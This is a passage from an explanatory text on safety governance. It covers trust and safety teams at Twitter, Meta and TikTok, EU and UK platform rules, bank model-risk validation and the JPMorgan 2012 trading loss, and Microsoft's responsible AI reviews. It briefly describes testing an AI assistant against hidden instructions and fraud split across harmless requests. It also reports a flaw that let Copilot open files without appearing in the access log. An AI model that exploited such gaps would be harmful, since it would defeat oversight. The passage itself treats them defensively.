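TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* shows which staff are best placed to make that argument. Product policy specialists and lawyers advise product teams, and the lawyers also advise on future products. In some companies, a product manager sets the strategy against one kind of abuse, such as hate speech, and is accountable for carrying it out. Investigators and operations staff pass on what they find, but others usually decide what to build. Contracted moderators see the most harm but are the furthest from product decisions. The operations team manages the contractor, so a moderator's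 observation may have to pass through two companies before a designer hears of it.

Even staff with direct access may not be welcome. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees often said colleagues treated them as a cost or an obstacle to new products. Staff outside the United States had the further difficulty of being asleep when senior managers in American offices made the decisions.

### Two product decisions at Twitter

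Trust and safety work changed the design of Twitter in 2021. Staff in Health, a product group that worked on abuse, built a prompt that asked users to reconsider before posting a reply with insulting language, but still let them send it. Unlike a ban or a deletion, the prompt appeared before anyone had broken a rule.

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a controlled experiment in which Twitter users who could receive the prompt posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets than users who could not. Some of the effect came from replies that users revised or deleted, but users who had seen the prompt also wrote fewer offensive tweets later. The effect is modest, but it comes from an experiment, which is better evidence than most safety teams can offer for their work.

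Twitter also overruled its trust and safety team in November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk wanted to sell the blue tick for $8 a month to anyone who would pay. Until then, it had shown that Twitter had checked an account's identity. Casey Newton and Zoë Schiffer reported in Platformer that the team gave the new management a seven-page list of risks and remedies. The team rated the impersonation of world leaders, companies and election officials as a highest-priority risk.

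Twitter launched the paid tick on 9 November without most of the remedies. Impersonators bought ticks at once, and one posing as the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was now free. Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, resigned the day after the launch, and Twitter suspended sales of the tick within the week. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million, partly because the paid tick deceived users about who had been verified.

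The staff who built the prompt had engineers, time for an experiment and a proposal that cost the company little. Those who warned about the tick could only give advice, had only a few days, and worked for an owner who was counting on the revenue. Their forecast was accurate and the right person received it before the launch, so better information would not have helped them.

### What European and British law added

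The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers online platforms of every size, but Peers (2026) explains that its most prominent rules apply only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks of their services every year and before deploying a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks, according to the text of Article 34 in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*.

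Article 41, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires each of these companies to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations. The function must have enough authority, resources and access to the management body, usually the board, to monitor whether the company obeys the Act. Compliance officers must make sure that the company identifies and reports its risks and takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. They also organise the independent audit, advise managers and employees, and cooperate with regulators.

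The head of the function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the board and may warn it about risks. The company cannot remove this person without the board's approval. The board must review the company's risk policies at least once a year, spend enough time on them and provide adequate resources.

These officers have a stronger mandate than data protection officers because they must ensure that the company acts against a risk. But they have weaker protection, since Article 41 lets a board remove a head of compliance whom it finds inconvenient. Only the board can make that decision, so a product executive cannot remove the head of compliance alone.

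Article 41 provides escalation on the scale of authority, but it gives nobody the right to block a release. Escalation achieves little when the person at the top wants the product. Musk had dissolved Twitter's board in October 2022 and become its only director. If Article 41 had applied then, a warning about the tick would in effect have gone to Musk, who had ordered it.

The article also protects compliance officers, who are a different group from the moderators, investigators and policy writers. A company can cut those teams and keep its head of compliance, as Meta did with the reviewers under its chief privacy officer. The Act gives compliance officers some grounds to object that such cuts leave the company unable to control its risks, but the board makes the final decision.

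British rules reach much smaller firms. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends that every provider of a service where users can encounter each other's content name someone accountable to its most senior governing body for its duties on illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Draft Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* defines accountable as "required to explain and justify actions or decisions" to that body. Ofcom also recommends that large services, and those with several kinds of risk, write down which senior managers are responsible for what. Large services with several kinds of risk should also have an independent team that checks whether their safety measures work.

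Ofcom's reason, given in *Volume 1 governance and risks management*, was that it was not satisfied that governance in the technology sector was "universally good enough". The codes took effect on 17 March 2025, according to RPC's *The Online Safety Act* (2025). They are recommendations, so a company may meet its legal duties in another way, but following them is the safest course.

The founder of a small recruitment site could name themselves as the accountable person and change nothing else. The measure is more useful in a larger firm, because if a product manager rejects employer verification, a colleague must now explain the consequences to the board. But the code gives that colleague no budget, protection from dismissal or power over the launch.

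Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a formal request for information. That manager commits a criminal offence if the company fails to comply and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. As with the American security chiefs, the personal risk concerns what the company tells an authority.

### The cuts since 2022

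Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's staff on 4 November 2022, saying there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Roth said at the time that the trust and safety group had lost only about 15 per cent of its staff. Staff losses continued, and they also affected the company's machine-learning ethics team. X later told Australia's online safety regulator that its trust and safety staff had fallen by 30 per cent, from 4,062 to 2,849, between October 2022 and May 2023.

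The reductions differed greatly between jobs. The number of contracted moderators at X fell by 12 per cent, from 2,613 to 2,305, while the number of engineers working on trust and safety fell by 80 per cent, from 279 to 55. X therefore kept much of its capacity to remove posts, but lost most of the people who could have built something like the 2021 prompt.

TikTok cut trust and safety jobs in Singapore and elsewhere in February 2025 and put several hundred British jobs at risk that August. It made more cuts in July 2026, including about 300 jobs in Dublin, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). TikTok said it was centralising the work in a few hubs to make its teams "scalable and agile". It did not attribute the 2026 cuts to AI moderation, though it promised to keep using new technology for safety.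 Centralising may save money, but the company can also lose staff who know a region's languages and slang.

Politics and technology both affected trust and safety work at Meta. In January 2025 the company announced that it would end its fact-checking programme, a decision that Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* attributes to Mark Zuckerberg's wish to please Donald Trump. In March 2026 it announced more advanced AI systems for moderation. That spring it cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

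Some moderation teams seem to have lost far more than a tenth of their staff. One Meta employee told The Guardian in November 2026 that the company now relied on "skeleton teams", some cut by half or two-thirds (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). This is one person's account, and Meta has not published a headcount that would confirm or refute it.

The Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half the moderation requests that people used to handle, and that Meta planned to raise the share above 90 per cent for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the report, says Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost was the reason and says the models do the job better.

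### American visas

The US government has made the work riskier for foreigners. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the State Department had sent consular officers a cable with instructions on H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreign staff. Officers were to check applicants' CVs and LinkedIn profiles for work in content moderation, fact-checking, compliance or online safety. If they found that an applicant had been responsible for or complicit in censoring protected speech in the United States, they were to seek to refuse the visa.

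The State Department went further on 23 December, barring five Europeans from the United States over what it called censorship of Americans. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and several campaigners against online hate and disinformation. One of the campaigners, Imran Ahmed, who already lived in the United States, sued, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

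Some moderators are still eligible under the cable. But someone who spent five years removing images of child abuse has the same job title as someone who removed political posts, and may have to explain the difference to a consular official. An occupation usually gains from having a recognised name, but some applicants now have a reason to leave this one off their profiles.

### The move to AI products

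Some trust and safety staff have moved to companies that build AI products. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules and part of the association's curriculum, led trust and safety at OpenAI until July 2023. Ordinary software companies need similar skills once they add an AI assistant.

Policy writers at a social network decide what users may post, but an AI assistant writes the text itself, so its rules have to cover what the assistant will do. If the recruitment site offers an assistant that drafts job adverts, fraudsters will use it to write better fake ones. A policy writer might decide that the assistant must never draft an advert that asks applicants for a deposit, but may mention the cost of a driving licence. Engineers can put that rule into the model's standing instructions or into a filter on its output, so the policy writer can change the product itself, which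 few of their predecessors could do.

Someone also has to test the rule. A security specialist would try to break into the assistant or trick it with hidden instructions, while trust and safety testers would use it as an ordinary customer does. Their field, as Cryst and colleagues define it, deals with harm that people cause "often using products the way they are designed to work". The testers might ask for a harmless advert, then a friendly message to applicants, then a polite payment reminder, and combine them to carry out the fraud. No single request breaks the rule, so the company may need to limit new accounts or review a customer's requests together.

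Checking automated moderation is the other growing task. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta told The Guardian its new systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 per cent more violations. Employees told the newspaper that the systems misunderstand nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get wrong decisions corrected.

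Both could be right. Imagine 100,000 posts, of which 90,000 are in English and 10,000 in Swahili. If human moderators misjudge 5 per cent of the posts in each language, they make 5,000 mistakes. An AI system that misjudges 3.5 per cent of the English posts and 12 per cent of the Swahili ones makes 4,350, or 13 per cent fewer. But mistakes on Swahili posts more than double, from 500 to 1,200.

To detect this, a company needs people who read Swahili to check a random sample blind. It also needs to count serious errors separately, since leaving up a death threat is worse than deleting a joke. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, sees real promise in the new systems. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the systems could reduce wrongful removals and give users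 better explanations, but also carry risks. A company that dismisses its Swahili moderators loses the people best able to tell whether the systems are improving moderation or causing harm.

Trust and safety staff may not keep this new work. eBay adopted its first internal list of prohibited AI uses in 2025, and its *Trusted Marketplace* assigns monitoring of that list to the company's responsible AI team.

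## Model risk: bank validators and the JPMorgan trading loss of 2012

Twitter's trust and safety staff could warn the company's owner about the paid tick, but they could not block it. From 2011 until April 2026, American regulators, by contrast, expected banks to employ validators who checked models they had not built and could stop the bank from using them. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's validators approved a model that halved the reported risk of a portfolio that later lost at least $6.2 billion.

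### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out what they expected in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. A third regulator, the FDIC, adopted the guidance in 2017. Many insurers and online lenders also copied it because it was unusually concrete.

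The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into an estimate. Examples include methods for calculating a credit score or the price of a bond that nobody has traded for a month. The inputs can include an expert's opinion, as long as the output is a number. A model can cause harm if it is wrong, or if it is sound but a bank uses it for something it wasn't designed for, such as applying a mortgage model to car loans.

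Each bank was to keep an inventory of the models it was using or developing, or had recently retired. An entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for building and validating it, and the dates of past and planned validations. One model's output often feeds another, so if a forecast of house prices is faulty, for example, a single list for the whole bank helps staff find every model that depends on it.

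Validators examine the theory, data and assumptions behind a model before the bank uses it. Once it is in use, they compare its predictions with outcomes, check whether customers or markets have changed, and look at how often staff override it. If loan officers keep reversing a model's refusals and those borrowers repay, the model probably needs revision. The guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year.

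### Effective challenge and the right to refuse

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on the validators' competence, incentives and influence. Competent validators have the technical skill to find a flaw and know the business well enough to judge how much it matters. Their incentives are sound if they have no stake in whether the model passes and their pay reflects the quality of their reviews. Their influence comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers.

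The Federal Reserve and OCC also suggested judging validators' influence by "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation led a bank to change a model or its use. Such a record is better evidence of influence than the validators' place on an organisation chart.

Suppose developers built a model for small business loans using only data from years of low unemployment. The validator could block its use, approve it only for loans under $50,000, or approve it for six months on condition that a person reviews every large loan. Under the guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until it has resolved them, except under very tight constraints. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Risk staff could grant temporary exceptions, but with deadlines and limits on use.

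A validator's refusal mattered in large part because of examiners, who work for the regulators and inspect banks' records. At the largest banks, they are present all year. The guidance was not a law, but an examiner who found a validator's objection on file with no proper response could criticise the bank. An executive who overruled a validator therefore had to be ready to explain the decision to someone outside the bank.

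### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. Its London traders also dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the net face value of this portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. The trades were so large that the press called the unknown trader behind them the London Whale.

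The investment office had a limit on its value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days, such as one in twenty. In January 2012 the portfolio broke the VaR limits of both the office and the whole bank for four days. Staff reported this to senior management, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon.

The traders could have ended the breach by reducing their positions. Instead, the investment office hurriedly adopted a new VaR model, which its analysts had developed because they thought the old one overstated risk. According to a summary of the Senate report in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the analyst who wrote the new model felt rushed and heavily pressured, worked for the traders rather than the risk managers, and had never built a VaR model before.

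The bank's independent Model Review Group approved the model in late January. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) shows that management had temporarily raised the bank-wide VaR limit because it expected the new model to produce a lower figure. Under the new model, the portfolio's VaR promptly fell by 50 per cent, which ended the breach and let the traders take more risk. The Senate inquiry found that the bank should have obtained the OCC's approval for the model but did not.

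Staff had to enter data into the new model by hand, and the model contained formula and calculation errors. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's investigation found a spreadsheet formula that lowered the VaR. The case-study site Forensic Legibility describes the mistake as dividing by the sum of two numbers instead of their average.

If a rate rises from 100 to 104, for example, dividing the change by the average of the two, 102, gives a movement of about 3.9 per cent. Dividing by their sum, 204, gives about 2 per cent. The error therefore makes every market movement look half as large as it was, and the portfolio look much safer. It may not explain the whole fall in VaR, since management expected a lower figure from the new method anyway.

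On 10 May the bank withdrew the model and went back to the old one. The portfolio had lost about $2 billion by then. The loss reached $4.4 billion by the end of June and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

### The $6.3 billion warning

Another of the bank's models, the comprehensive risk measure, did show the danger. It estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a year so bad that it would be expected only about once in a thousand years. The estimate rose from just under $2 billion on 4 January to $3.2 billion on 18 January. Technical problems then interrupted the calculations for five weeks. When they resumed, the estimate for 22 February was $6.3 billion.

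Peter Weiland, the investment office's chief market risk officer, received the result on 2 March and told the head of credit trading, Javier Martin-Artajo, that the numbers "look like garbage". On 7 March C. S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's central model risk group, explained that the model had not changed. The traders had added $33 billion of positions, which caused the increase.

Martin-Artajo disputed this. A week earlier his superior, Achilles Macris, had written to him that "we need to win on the methodology". The investment office's lead analyst then proposed splitting the trades between two risk models in whatever way gave the lowest capital charge. One of Venkatakrishnan's subordinates advised the analyst not to put such things in an email.

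Venkatakrishnan eventually convinced Ina Drew, the head of the investment office, but too late. The traders bought $40 billion of positions during March, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that heeding the measure early that month would have prevented the worst of the trades. The close match between the warning and the final loss is partly luck, because the $6.3 billion figure was based on the February portfolio. But the measure at least rose as the danger grew, while the new VaR model had just halved the reported risk.

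### Which condition failed

All three conditions failed, though in different people. The clearest failure was in incentives, because the author of the VaR model worked for the traders whose risk it measured. Regulators had warned in the 2011 guidance that users are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage. The traders and their analysts disputed the two models that showed high risk and adopted the one that showed less.

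The bank also fell short on competence. The model's author lacked experience, and the reviewers approved a model that depended on manual data entry, although guidance issued less than ten months earlier had identified spreadsheets as particularly prone to error. The bank's task force later called the model's approval and implementation "inadequate", as quoted in Wikipedia's *2012 JPMorgan Chase trading loss*.

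Venkatakrishnan's group was competent to explain the $6.3 billion figure and had no evident stake in the trades. It could argue with the traders but lacked the influence to stop them. Some risk managers inside the investment office did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office's practices, according to the trade publication CFO's account of the task force's report.

The Model Review Group had the power to block the new VaR model but approved it. A company that gives a safety reviewer a veto should therefore also ask who is hurrying the reviewer, and why.

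An accurate VaR model might not have prevented the loss either. Between January and April, the investment office breached its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times, and managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. JPMorgan also sent the OCC routine notices that a new model would sharply reduce the portfolio's reported risk, but the OCC's examiners did not ask why.

The Senate inquiry recommended investigating models that substantially lower reported risk. Similarly, a software company could have someone independent investigate whenever a product fails a safety test and its team then proposes a different test.

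### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, independence, and enough standing and influence to get changes made. But the regulators dropped the statements that control staff should have the authority to restrict a model and that a bank should reject one with severe deficiencies. They also accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with extra controls. JPMorgan's investment office would probably have claimed such a need in January 2012.

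The definition of a model is also narrower and now excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, although a statistical VaR model would still count. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The largest change for validators is that a bank no longer faces supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. Regulators can still act against breaches of the law and unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. Large banks will probably keep their validators, since the banks' own money is at stake, but an executive who overrules a validator now has less to fear from an examiner. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

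The new guidance covers conventional machine learning, such as a credit model, but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks. The regulators said these were too new and changing too fast. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of them.

Without waiting for new rules, bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

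In November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, in which it calls AI "super intelligence", following a presidential order. OCC (2026) suggests matching controls to the consequences of a failure rather than to how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework sets no requirements for banks, so a validator can cite it to support an argument but cannot use it to require anything.

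### What a machine-learning risk manager tests

Lenders and payment firms that aren't banks employ people for similar work, sometimes called machine-learning risk managers. These firms use models to estimate which borrowers will fail to repay or which card payments are fraudulent. A central task for these employees is to detect drift, a change in customers or conditions that makes a once accurate model unreliable.

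Suppose an online lender's model predicted that 4 per cent of 10,000 borrowers would default within a year, but 5.2 per cent did. The manager groups the borrowers by how they reached the lender.

| Source of borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's own website | 6,000 | 180 (3.0%) | 184 (3.1%) |
| New partner, a chain of phone shops | 4,000 | 220 (5.5%) | 336 (8.4%) |
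| All | 10,000 | 400 (4.0%) | 520 (5.2%) |

If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 40, so an excess of 120 needs another explanation. A recession could explain it, but would probably have affected the website's borrowers too. The model still works for them but fails for the phone shops' customers, who were not in the data its developers used. The manager can ask the lender to stop using the model for those customers, or to cap their loans, until the developers correct it.

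Waiting a year for defaults is expensive, so the manager also watches who is applying. Suppose the share of applicants with less than a year of credit history rises from 10 to 30 per cent, while the share of all others falls from 90 to 70 per cent. A common measure, the population stability index, takes the change in each group's share, multiplies it by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and adds the results:

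0.2 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) + (−0.2) × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27

Many lenders treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. A shift that large gives the manager a reason to check the model before losses occur. It doesn't prove the model is wrong, since the model may handle new borrowers well.

The manager also changes the inputs slightly, because a 1 per cent rise in an applicant's income should not reverse many decisions. The manager then compares the model with a much simpler one to see whether the added complexity is worth the extra risk, and checks whether the training data included anything the lender learned only after making the loan, such as a call from a debt collector. A model trained on such data does very well in tests but fails on real applicants.

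### Selling to banks and renting a language model

Software companies that sell models to banks face the same scrutiny. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to ask vendors how they had developed a model, how it had performed in tests and where it should not be used. A bank also had to validate its own use of the product. If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank could still vary the inputs and compare the outputs with those of other models. The 2026 guidance keeps much of this as sound practice. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that service providers, as well as banks, had relied heavily on the 2011 guidance.

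These questions can help a vendor's own risk manager, because engineers who would not otherwise make time for a drift test may do so if a large customer will not sign without one. But this help depends on the customer, and smaller banks may ask fewer questions now that the guidance is aimed mainly at large banks.

The method works less well for the summary assistant that the invented company built on a rented language model. The assistant produces text, so it did not clearly fit even the 2011 definition of a model, which required quantitative output. The bank's validator, like the software company, cannot examine the training data. The validator also has no defaults to count a year later, so someone has to compare each summary with the original files and decide what counts as an error.

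The assistant may also summarise the same files differently each time. If a serious fault appears in one run out of fifty, a validator who runs the test twenty times has about a two in three chance of missing it.

Version changes are probably the hardest problem. The responsible AI engineer's August test for missing deadlines applies only to the model the company was renting at the time. If the supplier replaces that model in November, the company may not notice until its annual review the following summer. Product managers, too, are often unsure what has changed in a bought-in model.

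The software company can negotiate for advance notice, stay on a fixed version for as long as the supplier offers it, and rerun the same few hundred files after every change. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework allows for some of this: it lets banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to models that give varying answers or that a supplier updates continuously.

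The inventory, the written limits on use and the reviewer with no stake in the launch all suit the assistant. But a validator who measured only the accuracy of the assistant's summaries would have missed the salary leak, because the salaries it showed the contractor were correct.

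## Responsible AI teams at Microsoft, Twitter and Google

The responsible AI teams at Microsoft, Twitter and Google mostly had only their employers' policies to cite, whereas bank validators could cite regulators' guidance when they refused a model. Each company could therefore decide where its team sat, what it could demand and how long it lasted. Microsoft built reviews into its release process. Twitter had a small group within engineering that could publish its findings. Google has moved its teams between research, compliance and public affairs several times since 2021.

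### Microsoft's committee and its rulebook

Microsoft started with a committee called Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), which it set up in 2017, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). Aether could only advise senior executives, but Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped to found it, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales on the committee's advice and had written limits on use into other contracts.

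A committee can consider a few hard cases but not every product, so Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI in 2019. The office writes the company's AI rules, assigns duties and leads reviews of high-risk uses. It belongs to the legal and corporate affairs organisation under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Aether's researchers continued to study technical questions.

The office's main rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. Microsoft made a second version public in 2022. It sets out what product teams must do before release, starting with an impact assessment. Microsoft has since rewritten the standard, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a version with core requirements for every model, platform and application, and extra ones for particular situations, such as AI agents that act on a user's behalf. More than 80 employees from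 over 30 teams helped write the new version.

Product divisions have part-time or full-time "champions" who help their colleagues follow the Standard, and a vice-president in each area is responsible for the results. Those vice-presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council, which Smith leads with the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council meets every quarter, and a board committee also receives reports.

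### A sensitive-use review

The Office of Responsible AI bans or limits some uses of AI in advance. Microsoft calls these restricted uses in its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The office reviews other uses, called sensitive uses, case by case. A use is sensitive if foreseeable use or misuse of the product could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

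Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the review of one such product, Smart Impression. Radiologists end a report on a scan with an "impression", a short summary of what matters for the patient's care. Smart Impression drafts this summary from the radiologist's findings.

A review begins when a product team fills in its impact assessment, usually with a champion's help, and sees that the product may meet one of the three criteria. The team must then report the product to the Sensitive Uses team, whose specialists include engineers, lawyers and social scientists. They confirm whether the criteria apply. Cases with a particularly high impact also go to a panel with expertise in subjects such as human rights and privacy.

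The reviewers and the product team then list what could go wrong. For Smart Impression, the main danger was a draft that didn't match the findings. It might mention a tumour the radiologist never recorded, or leave out which lung a shadow was in. For every release, the product team had to count each type of discrepancy separately, using automated tests and practising radiologists.

The reviewers then issue requirements, which often go beyond the Standard. Smart Impression stays off until a radiologist asks for a draft, and the radiologist must review and sign the draft before it can enter a patient's record. Radiologists can also report errors from inside the product.

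Microsoft next released the feature to just over 100 radiologists, who used it on 40,000 reports. The company changed the model after interviews and site visits. By the end of a wider public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. Those figures show that the drafts were useful, but they are weak evidence of accuracy, because a tired radiologist may accept a wrong draft and so raise the acceptance rate.

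Microsoft's review is mandatory, with binding requirements and a route for escalation. The company describes the final check on generative AI products as more of a negotiation, in which senior experts who find gaps work out further safeguards with the product team and its leaders. The office's strongest power is probably the list of restricted uses, because it settles what the office will refuse before anyone has a launch date to defend.

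### What changed in Microsoft's products

In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers software that guessed people's emotions, age or gender from their faces, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, who runs the Office of Responsible AI, said that experts disagreed about how to define emotions and that the guesses might not hold across regions and groups. Microsoft kept some of these functions for an app that describes the world to blind people. It also began requiring customers to apply for access to facial recognition and state what they wanted it for.

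The Standard gave Microsoft a reason to review each function of its face product, but outsiders had complained for years. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that Microsoft's software misjudged the gender of about 21 per cent of the darker-skinned women in its test and none of the lighter-skinned men. The office probably did not discover the problem, though its rule ended the feature.

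Microsoft's synthetic voice service, which can imitate a particular speaker, went through a sensitive-use review. By 2022 customers had to apply for access and accept limits on use, and the person whose voice they wanted to copy had to record a statement of consent. A later review covered Copilot Voice, a talking version of Microsoft's assistant. Testers worried that the assistant might start to mimic the person speaking to it, so the product team added a check that blocks any output that differs too much from the voices users can choose.

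Some reviews end with Microsoft refusing a project. Smith said in 2019 that a Californian police force had wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped, and that Microsoft turned it down because the errors would fall mostly on women and minorities. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* also reports that the company says it has declined to build certain applications.

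Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, was reviewed before its release in 2026. It can open only what its user can already open, a rule that would have prevented the salary leak at the invented company. It also asks before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission.

The reviews don't catch everything. Microsoft reports that outside researchers found a way to make Copilot open files without the access appearing in the log that customers use to see who has read what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. Before the fix, a customer investigating a leak could have unknowingly relied on an incomplete log.

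Customers also prompt changes to features that reviewers have approved. Microsoft's office assistant passed its reviews with a single setting that controlled web searches and several other features. Administrators who worried about data leaving the company asked for a separate switch for web searches, and Microsoft added one in November 2024.

### Counting reviews and people

Microsoft handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases from July 2025 to June 2026, compared with 300 in 2023, bringing the total since 2019 to over 1,900. More than 30 per cent of the latest cases involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30 per cent concerned systems built for a single customer. Over the same period, almost 2,500 generative AI products and features went through a separate pre-release review.

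That is nearly 50 a week, so Microsoft sorts them automatically. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software sends them the requirements that fit the level of risk. Like Meta's questionnaire, this system fails if a team misunderstands its own product. Microsoft says it has added quality checks. Their value depends on how often they overturn a team's answers. A count of reviews can't show that, or how many products the reviewers delayed.

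Microsoft said in 2024 that its "responsible AI community" had grown from 350 to more than 400 people in the second half of 2023, more than half of them working on responsible AI full-time. The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) estimated that this was at most 4 per cent of the company's AI workforce. The percentage is rough because the advocacy group had to guess how much time the part-timers spent and used an outside count of AI staff from the year before. The headline figures in the 2026 report are about reviews instead of people. If the number of specialists has grown more slowly than the number of cases, each case now gets less of their time.

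### The team Microsoft closed

Until March 2023 Microsoft also had an ethics and society team inside its AI organisation. The Office of Responsible AI wrote rules, and this team helped designers and engineers apply them and wrote new ones where none existed. A former employee recalled in International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* that product staff would read the office's principles and say "I don't know how this applies".

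The team had about 30 people in 2020 and only about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. According to Platformer, the executive who announced that reorganisation told the team that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (2023) reports that the remaining members learned on a video call on 6 March 2023 that they would lose their jobs too. Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs at the time.

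Current and former employees said that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to tie its principles closely to product design (Schiffer and Newton, 2023, *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*). Microsoft answered that its product teams now employed people "accountable for ensuring we put our A.I. principles into practice" (quoted in Schiffer and Newton, 2023, and in Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*).

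Microsoft's total number of responsible AI staff did rise later that year. But a specialist inside a product team answers to that team's managers, and seven people who had spent years on the same problem had knowledge that a new champion would lack. For example, Platformer reported that the ethics team had warned that an image generator for the search engine Bing could imitate living artists, and had proposed blocking their names. Former employees said Microsoft launched a trial without that safeguard, but the company said it had changed the tool in response to the warning.

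Scott's position is also awkward because he is one of two leaders of the council that hears about unresolved AI risks and, by this account, he was pressing for speed. That is normal in a company, since somebody has to weigh speed against risk, but it means an escalated objection may reach someone who already wants the release.

### Twitter's automatic crop

In 2018 Twitter began cropping the photographs in its feed with software trained on records of human eye movements to predict where people would look first. In September 2020 users posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and the preview often showed the white one. Twitter replied that it had tested the software for bias before release and found none, but promised to look again.

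In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), three Twitter researchers tested whether the company's cropping software favored people by race or gender. They randomly paired photographs of celebrities whose race and gender were on record, joined each pair into one image, and noted which person the software selected. They repeated this for thousands of pairs. If the software favored neither group, it would select each about equally often, a standard known as demographic parity.

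| Comparison | Difference from parity | Group the crop favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 8% | Women |
| White and Black people | 4% | White people |
| White and Black women | 7% | White women |
| White and Black men | 2% | White men |

Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures of women to focus on their bodies. The researchers found little evidence of this. About three in every 100 pictures in each group had a crop centred somewhere other than the head, often on something like the number on a sports shirt.

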